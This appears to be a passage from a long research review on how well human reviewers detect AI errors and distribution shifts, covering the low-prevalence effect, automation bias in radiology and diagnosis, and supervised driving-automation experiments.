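When failures are rare, a checker's agreement with clinicians is an especially poor guide to what share of the failures it catches. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an AI system checks the safety of 100 medical notes written by another AI system. It disagrees with clinicians about ten, passing five unsafe notes and rejecting five safe ones. Its agreement rate is 90% whether it caught 45 of 50 unsafe notes or none of five. The same arithmetic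 applies to a human checker, which is why Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged notes.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every error whose outcome they learn. But many reviewers have to search for errors, and people searching for something rare often miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

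In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, such as a hammer. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a more reassuring explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

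| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were thus response errors, in which people had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, because a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their participants took less than three seconds on average.

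The best evidence against this optimism comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

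The comparison is imperfect because one reading took place in a clinic and the other in an experiment where the radiologists knew that no patient's care was at stake. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have made people more careful in the clinic. It is harder to rule out that people search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

The overall evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated this number. Rarity did not reliably change how well people could tell targets from other things, and professionals were not clearly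 less susceptible than novices. Some studies find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when the lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

Reviewers would therefore have a higher threshold for objecting. A reviewer who expects few errors misses more of them but also overrides fewer correct recommendations, so d and c in the break-even formula both fall.

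For extremely rare targets, the miss rate may be much higher. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were players looking for 78 kinds of illegal items. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

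### Does the effect carry over to reviewing a model?

A reviewer who checks a good model is also looking for something rare, so the effect will probably carry over to some extent. It may well be worse than in the experiments, because the participants knew what a hammer looks like, and nobody can tell a reviewer in advance what an unforeseen failure will look like. Errors do become common once a large shift begins, which should make reviewers more willing to object. But Fleck and Mitroff told their participants before each set of displays how common the tools would be, whereas nobody tells reviewers at a hospital with faulty thermometers that errors have become more common.

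However, laboratory results may overstate the effect for reviewers, who seldom get immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because this constantly reminded them that targets were rare.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, studied a situation closer to a reviewer's, in which a model decides easy cases itself and passes difficult ones to a person. They showed that such models tend to pass on one type of case far more often than the others. They then gave 226 participants 150 galaxy images that a model had passed on, to classify as smooth or not smooth. When most of the images were of one type, people became less accurate on that type, which is not what the low-prevalence effect predicts. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and began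 to doubt their own correct answers, but this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. If reviewers behave like this, a long run of correct recommendations might lead them to override some of those recommendations, which would raise c.

A reviewer's effort may matter as much as their perception. A reviewer who believes that errors are rare has less reason to check the file. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, which looked up more figures when the stated error rate was higher. In one of the experiments, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it had looked up a line that exposed it, so its failures came from not looking. The paper makes no direct claim about people, but Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and similarly attributed most misses to lapses of attention.

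Reviewers who miss 30% of errors could still detect large failures. If they miss that share both before and after a shift, they need about 220 cases instead of 150 to notice a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and nine instead of six to notice a rise from 5% to 45%. They also no longer have to wait for outcomes, because they find the errors themselves.

Pooling helps less here than with known outcomes, because reviewers who see the same mix of cases share the same bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. If each voter is right with probability p, a majority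 of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p when p is below one half. When a quarter or more of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed fewer than half of the cancerous cells, and voting reduced the misses.

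## Laboratory experiments with advice that worsens and cases the model was not trained for

The calculations in the last section describe an ideal observer who counts errors. Experiments can show what ordinary people do. Some experimenters make a model's advice worse partway through a session, which tests whether people notice the change and adapt. Others mix in cases unlike those the model was trained on, which tests only whether people correct individual cases, because nothing changes over time.

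### Advice that secretly gets worse

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort 216 images into two categories, twice. Some people distinguished photographs from AI-generated pictures, and others sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. Everyone worked alone in the first session. In the second, at least a day later, each image came with an answer said to be from an AI, and the best performers could win a bonus.

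The AI was simulated, and a random draw determined whether each piece of advice was correct. The probability of correct advice was 90% for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% for 24 images each, and 90% again for the last 72. Participants knew that the AI could make errors but were not told that its accuracy would change. Any feedback they received was limited to practice images.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance as sensitivity (d′), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart regardless of which answer they favour. It is calculated by converting the share of fakes and the share of real photographs that a person calls fake to positions on a normal curve, then subtracting the second from the first. Someone who calls 84% of the fakes and 16% of the real photographs fake has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If they instead called 84% of the real photographs fake, they would catch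 just as many fakes but have a d′ of zero.

Participants working alone had an average d′ of 0.95. With the advice, their average was about 2.0 at first, fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 in the bad phase, and then returned to about 2.0. At these levels, a person who favours neither answer would be correct about 68% of the time alone, 84% with good advice and 75% with bad advice. Averaged over the whole bad phase, people still did better with the advice than without it.

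Participants accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. The paper's counts of how often the advice contradicted their first-session answers imply that they had already made the same mistake alone on 33% of the images with wrong advice. The wrong advice therefore added about 12 percentage points of error, so most of the 45% was not automation bias. The correct advice removed about 19 points of error on the other images.

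People showed little sign of becoming more careful as the advice got worse. Peters and Scharlau give acceptance rates only for the whole session, but if people had accepted 86% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice in every phase, their accuracy would have been as follows.

| Advice correct | People with the advice | Difference from always following the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 82% | −8 points |
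| 75% | 78% | +3 points |
| 60% | 73% | +13 points |
| 45% | 69% | +24 points |

This gives 82% in the good phases and an average of 73% in the bad phase, close to the 84% and 75% that the measured d′ implies. The check is rough because an average d′ doesn't convert exactly into an average percentage. Still, both the fall and the recovery are about what we would expect if people never changed how they used the AI.

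In the break-even formula, these reviewers had a c of almost 8 points. In the bad phase the AI lost 30 points of accuracy on average and the reviewers recovered 13 of them, so d was about 0.44. Reviewers could achieve this respectable d without noticing that the AI had got worse, because people who reject advice fairly often will reverse many errors once errors become common. But they also keep rejecting good advice the rest of the time, so with k = 1 the model would have to be broken 36% of the time before review improved accuracy overall. In the experiment it was broken a third of the time, and the participants were almost as accurate as the AI, at 79.3% correct against 79.7%.

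### Why the change was hard to notice

Without feedback, participants had little evidence of how accurate the AI was. Lu and Yin's participants, who also couldn't see outcomes, judged a model by how often it agreed with them, but agreement is a very weak signal in this experiment. Someone who is right two thirds of the time alone will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 37% of the images, if their mistakes are independent of the AI's (2/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.90). When the AI's accuracy drops to 75%, disagreement rises only to 42%.

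By the formula from the last section, someone who learned every outcome would need about 33 images to detect this drop, while someone who counted only disagreements would need about 580. Even after all 72 images of the bad phase, someone counting disagreements would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change.

People can do better than this if some errors are obvious. The experiment probably made errors easier to spot, because the wrong answers were random and the supposed AI got easy images wrong as often as hard ones. Real models often make mistakes on images that people also find hard.

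Participants' ratings of the AI suggest that they did notice something. Peters and Scharlau asked them five times during the session how much they trusted and distrusted its advice, on a seven-point scale. The published accounts conflict on which way the ratings moved. The paper's abstract and *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, Peters's conference abstract on the same study, report that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. The paper's results section and conclusion report the opposite.

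The regression tables don't settle the question. The relevant comparison gives the rating at the end of the bad phase a weight of +2 and each of the two earlier ratings a weight of −1, so a positive coefficient should mean the rating rose. Read literally, the coefficients of +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust support the abstract.

However, the paper also reads the signs of these comparisons in reverse for another question, how much people thought they were using the advice. Read literally, those signs would mean that people reported using the advice most when it was worst and less as it improved. It seems more likely that the printed weights have the wrong sign and that trust fell. Peters's later dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also reports a fall in trust and a rise in distrust.

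If that is right, participants' trust ratings changed separately from their decisions. Trust did not clearly change after the first block of worse advice, when the AI was still right 75% of the time. It had dropped by the end of the bad phase and stayed down after the advice improved, while performance immediately returned to its old level. This gives some hope for the system-level alarm, because a reviewer who keeps using a model as before may still be able to say that it has got worse. But participants gave these ratings because they were asked to, and the experiment gives no evidence that they would have reported the decline unprompted.

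Lower trust would not necessarily have led to better decisions. Participants who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice. People with more trust therefore seem to accept more advice in general, so a loss of trust would tend to raise both c and d.

The same problem appeared when Peters and Scharlau tried to create distrust directly by telling about half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warned participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the others. Their d′ also improved slightly less over the first session. The study had four smaller experiments (two kinds of image, each in a laboratory and online), and the warning helped in only one of them. Peters suggests that people's experience with the advice may have outweighed an instruction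 they heard at the beginning.

In a follow-up, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) looked for a sign of distrust that doesn't depend on what people say. They measured visual attention and found that wrong classifications reduced people's attentional capacity, which is roughly how much they can take in within a given time. They found no indication that this response helped people judge the classifications afterwards.

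### After the AI is gone

Switching off a bad model doesn't immediately undo its influence on the people who used it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 100 people classified items with recommendations from a biased AI, while 99 others worked without any. The assisted group made more mistakes on the type of item the researchers tracked, and its mistakes increased from the first block to the second. When the researchers withdrew the AI, the group made fewer mistakes, but still significantly more than the people who had never had help.

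This is a problem for fallback, because people who have learned the model's mistakes will remove fewer of the added errors than the half assumed in the earlier example of a 100-day shift. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, since the phase without the AI came right after the phase with it and contained only five items of the relevant type. The AI in the experiment was also biased from the start, whereas experienced staff whose model fails after years of working well have had less opportunity to learn the wrong answers, unless the failure goes unnoticed for a long time.

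### Cases unlike the training data

Liu and colleagues created out-of-distribution cases by withholding part of the data from the model's training. Two of their three tasks use American court records. In one, people predict whether a defendant released before trial will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the other, they predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. In the third task, people read a short online biography and guess which of five professions the person has. That model learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution.

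Liu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the data and chose those that reduced the AI's accuracy the most, so these splits are not typical shifts. If people can't help here, they are unlikely to help under milder splits of the same data.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. They were split into six groups of 216. One group had no AI help. Two groups saw the AI's predictions and explanations in training but not while deciding, and the other three saw them in both phases. The accuracy of people without help and of the AI alone was as follows.

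| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrial violation | In-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial violation | Out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | In-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | In-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On in-distribution cases, all groups did significantly worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution cases, they still did significantly worse in the profession task but performed about as well as the AI in the two court tasks, where the few groups that did better than the AI did not do so by a statistically significant margin.

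The gap in the court tasks is smaller because the AI got worse, not because people corrected its mistakes. In the pretrial task, the AI's accuracy fell by 13 points, while that of people working alone fell by 5. Young defendants were harder for both to predict. People and the AI were each right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so a reviewer could add almost nothing. Participants also saw the same seven attributes as the model, so they had no extra information, and their common sense apparently helped little.

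The profession task weakens the argument for review more. People alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, while the AI was less accurate on the short ones. Even on those, the AI was still 8 points more accurate than people alone, and reviewers continued to lower its accuracy.

### Agreement with wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people's answers matched the AI's. In the court tasks, the answers matched roughly 10 percentage points less often on out-of-distribution cases. People also agreed with wrong predictions less often on these cases, in all six groups in the pretrial task and three of the six in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes out of distribution.

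That interpretation does not explain why, in the pretrial task, the drop also appeared among people who had no AI help and so saw no predictions to react to. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups with a significant drop had no predictions in front of them when they decided.

When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with a wrong prediction means making the same mistake. The result therefore shows that people's mistakes and the model's overlap less on young defendants, not that people recognise the model's mistakes. One possible reason is that these models were linear, and a linear model extends the trend it found for age to people younger than any in its training data, whereas people may not.

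Review still benefits when people and the model make different mistakes, because reviewers can't correct errors they would also have made. But showing people the prediction reduces this advantage. In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer while deciding generally agreed with its out-of-distribution mistakes more often than those who didn't. If reviewers see the model's output first, as in most of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, review loses some of the independent judgment it is supposed to add.

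In the profession task, by contrast, agreement with the AI was slightly higher on the short, out-of-distribution biographies, although the difference was not significant in most groups. Agreement with wrong predictions mostly stayed the same, while agreement with correct ones rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt more confident when they had more text to read, and so overruled the AI more often on long biographies. If so, their confidence was misplaced, because the group without help was less accurate on long biographies than on short ones.

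In pilot-study interviews with 15 participants from a university, some said they disagreed with the model when an explanation contradicted their intuition. One rejected a prediction because the model treated drug offences as a sign that the defendant would break the terms of release, while the participant considered them minor. Another could not see why a violent offence should count as a sign that the defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues think there may be a good reason for that pattern, since people facing serious charges have more to lose. People who override a model on intuition will therefore sometimes reject valid but surprising patterns as well as faulty ones. In the main experiment, letting people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed made them find the AI's help more useful, but did not reduce their agreement with wrong predictions.

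### What could reconcile the results

People relied on the model less for unfamiliar cases in the court tasks and slightly more in the profession task. In the experiment with worsening advice, their reliance stayed about the same throughout. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied on a model more under covariate shift. According to Liu and colleagues, Chiang and Yin's participants knew about the shift, so ignorance of it can't explain their greater reliance.

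These results make more sense if reliance depends mainly on how sure people are of their own answers. A person who finds a case difficult has reason to rely on the model, even if the case is also difficult for the model. Covariate shift often produces such cases, because inputs that are unusual for the model tend to be unusual for people too. Relying on the model more in these cases can be sensible, as it was on the short biographies, where the AI was right 77% of the time and people alone were right 68% of the time.

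Self-confidence doesn't explain the court tasks very well. Young defendants were harder for people as well as for the AI, yet people agreed with the AI less often. Familiarity with the task may matter, since most people have opinions about what makes someone likely to commit a crime and may stick to them when the AI predicts otherwise. But the court tasks and the profession task also differ in the number of possible answers, the AI's accuracy and the kind of data people see, and three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

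The size of the drop in accuracy also matters. Peters and Scharlau lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 45%, and people's ratings changed only towards the end of that decline. Liu and colleagues' AI lost at most 13 percentage points, or about one extra error in the ten out-of-distribution cases each person saw, so nobody could have detected a change in the model.

Feedback might make the largest difference, but neither experiment gave participants any after practice. The figures of 33 and 580 images suggest that people who learn the outcomes could react to a moderate drop within an hour. They might also overreact and, out of algorithm aversion, reject good advice.

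If people rely on a model more when they are less confident in their own judgment, the kind of shift should affect how much review helps. A data error such as the faulty thermometers doesn't change a nurse's confidence, so she has no reason to rely on the model more. But a new disease makes her less confident, so she may rely on the model more just as it becomes less accurate. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of shift.

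### What lay participants and short sessions leave out

In some ways, these experiments probably overstate how well people would catch failures at work. Peters and Scharlau's participants received wrong advice on one image in ten even in the good phases, and they had been told that the AI could make mistakes. Reviewers of a very reliable model get fewer reminders that it can be wrong. The AI's whole decline in accuracy also took place within 72 images. If a model lost the same accuracy over two years, a reviewer would have no clear before and after to compare.

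Other features of the experiments put the participants at a disadvantage. They could not consult a file, talk to a patient or ask a colleague, so they had no chance to find the kind of contradiction that exposes a data error in a single case. They also could not switch the AI off or report it. Someone who concluded that it was broken could only reject more of its advice, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether reviewers would raise an alarm. The participants also had little at stake. Peters and Scharlau paid the three best performers in the laboratory 40 euros each, and they warn that their results may not carry over to medicine, law or finance.

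Lack of skill may be the largest handicap. A person who is right two thirds of the time learns little from disagreeing with an AI, because the person is often the one who is wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time would disagree with an equally accurate AI in 18% of cases, and in 30% if the AI's accuracy fell to 75%. By the same formula, the expert would need about 70 cases to detect the drop without feedback, compared with 580 for the lay participant. This assumes that the expert and the AI make mistakes independently and that the shift does not affect the expert's accuracy.

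## Experiments with doctors, drivers and system operators

The estimate that an expert could detect a moderate drop in an AI's accuracy within about 70 cases assumes that the expert judges each case independently. But at work, reviewers usually see the model's answer first. Experiments with doctors show how independently they judge a case when that answer is wrong. Experiments with drivers and other operators show what happens when a machine fails after working well for a while.

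### Doctors who receive wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of images the radiologists rated correctly, shown here with a calculated break-even share.

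| Radiologists' experience | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Share of wrong suggestions at which review breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

To get the last column, suppose that a share w of the AI's suggestions is wrong, so the AI alone is right in a share 1 − w of cases. If a radiologist is right in a share a of cases after a correct suggestion and a share b after a wrong one, their overall accuracy is a(1 − w) + bw. This is higher than the AI's accuracy when w > (1 − a)/(1 − a + b). In the experiment w was 30%, so the AI alone was right in 70% of cases. The very experienced radiologists were right in 71%, and the other two groups in 62% and 64%.

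Experienced radiologists went wrong after a correct suggestion about as often as inexperienced ones, but they were right after a wrong suggestion more than twice as often. In the break-even formula, c stayed at 18 to 20 points while d rose from about 0.20 to 0.46. This c is probably too high, because a radiologist who picks a neighbouring category may still recommend the same care. Automation bias doesn't account for all of the low values of d, because radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images without any suggestion. The comparison here is only between wrong and correct suggestions.

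Even so, professional training gave less protection than one might expect. Peters and Scharlau's lay participants accepted 45% of wrong advice, and the very experienced radiologists made mistakes on 55% of the images with wrong suggestions. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, since the lay participants chose between only two answers.

Radiologists may make these errors partly because they look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study from July 2026 in which the AI wrongly marked some mammograms as clear. Readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they find) fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on fewer points in these images and looked at them for less time. As with the low-prevalence effect, readers who expect to find nothing have less reason to keep searching.

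Doctors on a hospital ward have more evidence to check an AI against than radiologists, who often have only the image that the AI analysed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the cases came without AI predictions. Six came with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

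The bias resembles an error that distribution shift can cause. If most very old patients with breathing trouble at one hospital have pneumonia, a model trained there may learn to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. It will then make mistakes at a hospital where most such patients have heart failure.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Jabbour and colleagues also gave about half of the clinicians explanations highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these highlights showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even a single case therefore contained direct evidence that the model was broken. Yet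 with explanations, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the improvement over 11.3 could easily be chance.

In a real hospital, switching off such a model would help far more than explaining it, because the clinicians were 11 points more accurate without it.

Doctors who have studied AI, and who can choose whether to consult it, might be more careful. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial of how doctors use ChatGPT-4o, a language model, in diagnosis. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to ignore the model's recommendations. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among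 AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The errors evidently still misled doctors who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

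### When experience helps

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment in which very experienced readers seemed unaffected by an AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Each group probably had only three readers, so the result for the very experienced group is fragile.

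These experts may have done better than the very experienced mammogram readers because of the kind of error the AI made. Some of its false alarms came from harmless variants of normal anatomy, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Specialists see these lookalikes regularly and learn to tell them from aneurysms. If that is the reason, experience protects mainly against mistakes the expert has seen before, and less against the new kinds of failure that defenders of review care most about.

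How easily a reviewer can check the answer probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. This fits the difference between the mammogram study and the one by Jabbour and colleagues. Radiologists' accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower after a wrong suggestion than after a correct one. Clinicians in the Jabbour study, who had a full set of test results, were only 14 points less accurate with the biased model than with the ordinary one when neither gave explanations. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers scored the answers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

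### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The doctors in these experiments saw a planted error every few cases. People who supervise a reliable machine may wait much longer for an error, and they usually have other work to do. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft. The volunteers handled the steering and fuel while software monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The gauges were in plain view, so the volunteers could catch what the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

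After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the people whose software had changing reliability. When other volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference.

The volunteers' trouble came partly from having other tasks, which qualifies Bainbridge's claim that people can't keep watching for rare events for more than half an hour. This doesn't help hospitals much, because nurses always have other tasks. Every hospital also wants to buy a steady model, but the result suggests that supervision works worst with one.

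The volunteers still saw many failures, whereas someone who reviews a good model may see only one in several years. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites this experiment as an example of the "first-failure effect", in which people respond very poorly the first time that a previously perfect machine fails. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved people's routine performance but left them less able to recover when something went wrong.

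Victor and colleagues tested the first-failure effect with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each drove for 30 minutes, at up to 70 km/h, in a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind a lead car. The lead car then swerved to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a parked car about three seconds ahead. Drivers could glimpse the object from a bend roughly ten seconds earlier.

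In the first of three experiments, the researchers asked 30 drivers to supervise the car but also told them that it was designed to drive itself the whole way. The car braked for the obstacle on its own, and only one driver steered before it did. Eleven drivers had taken their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. All 76 drivers had written instructions saying that the car had limitations and that they had to intervene, and they received reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Sixty also attended a half-hour class, which taught them that the car did not detect objects on the road and showed a video of what to do. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The class made little difference, with crash rates of 27% among those who took it and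 31% among those who had only the written instructions. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either, since 9 of the 30 drivers with that rule crashed.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers to find out what went wrong. Drivers who trusted the car to handle the obstacle showed surprise about as early as those who didn't, but they steered later. The median high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the median low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 high-trust drivers, some of whom never touched the wheel. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told it wouldn't. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced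 some ratings.

The radiologists in the eye-tracking study looked less, whereas these drivers looked but then waited for the machine to act. Reminders to pay attention can help only with the first problem. A nurse who sees an odd sepsis score could make the same mistake as the drivers if she assumes the software has already accounted for whatever looks odd.

Seeing the car fail once did not reliably prevent this either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag. A group of 16 is too small to rule out some improvement.

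Without a driver, the car in Victor and colleagues' experiment would have hit the obstacle every time, but 55 of the 76 drivers avoided it. That is a d of 0.72, higher than even the very experienced mammogram readers achieved. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers can't be completely relied on to fill in for the automation, which is right if the standard is a safe car, but supervision still prevented most of the crashes. The conditions were favourable in one respect, because a bag in the road is enough to reveal the error and drivers already know how to steer around it.

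However, people who take over from a machine do worse than people who were doing the task all along. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, drivers reacted later to hazards and had less time before a collision when they supervised the automation than when they drove manually. An institution that counts on people as a fallback should not assume that they will perform as well as they did before it adopted the model.

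### How a planted error differs from a real shift

The main experiments placed their participants in rather different positions.

| Experiment | Warning | How often the machine was wrong | Other evidence in view | Job tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | None, and ten correct suggestions came first | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | The mammogram | Case-level correction |
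| Jabbour and colleagues | None, though explanations showed the bias to some | 3 of 6 predictions came from a biased model | Symptoms, test results, X-ray | Case-level correction |
| Qazi and colleagues | A general course on AI | 3 of 6 recommendations | The written case | Case-level correction |
| Victor and colleagues, without automatic braking | Explicit instructions, and a class for 60 of 76 drivers | Once or twice in 30 minutes | The road | Case-level correction and immediate fallback |

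None of these experiments tested the system-level alarm. Nobody asked the doctors whether the model as a whole had stopped working, and those who saw only three wrong or biased predictions could hardly have known.

The planted errors were also far more common than errors under a moderate shift, so the doctors' results probably overstate how well reviewers would do under such a shift. Ten correct suggestions are likewise a weak substitute for years of good experience with a model.

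Researchers can plant an error only if they know the right answer, so these experiments use cases in which the available evidence is good enough to determine it. Concept shift can make such evidence misleading, even to an expert. Experiments with planted errors are therefore a better guide to how well reviewers catch data errors than to how well they catch errors caused by new diseases.

Reviewers may well do better against crude data errors than they did in the experiments. The wrong BI-RADS categories and diagnoses had to be plausible, or participants would have seen through the experiment, but real faults need not be plausible. For example, a sepsis risk of 100% is much easier to doubt when the patient's temperature is normal and was simply recorded in Fahrenheit.

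Whether people know what sort of failure to expect also matters. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise the signs of predictable failures. The drivers then changed where they looked before such failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than at unpredictable ones. Nobody can train people this way for an unforeseen shift. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that even the obstacle on the test track was a declared limitation of the car, not a fault in a system that should have worked. Drivers who face an undeclared fault have less reason to expect trouble, so more than 28% of them might crash.

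However, the participants knew that they were in an experiment. A safety driver was on board during the test-track drives, and some of those who crashed said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. In the second experiment, two of the five drivers who hit the bag said that they had decided not to intervene. Some of these drivers might have swerved on a public road.

Like Peters and Scharlau's lay participants, the doctors could not gather more evidence by talking to a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

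## Whether people notice inputs altered to fool a classifier

In the experiments with doctors, researchers planted wrong advice next to an unaltered image or case. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that the model produces wrong advice. Human reviewers seem likely to handle this kind of failure best, because the attacker exploits the model's weaknesses, and people have different ones. Groh gives the example of a stop sign with a small sticker on it, which the software may misread but a driver still recognizes.

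### How a tiny change can flip a model's answer

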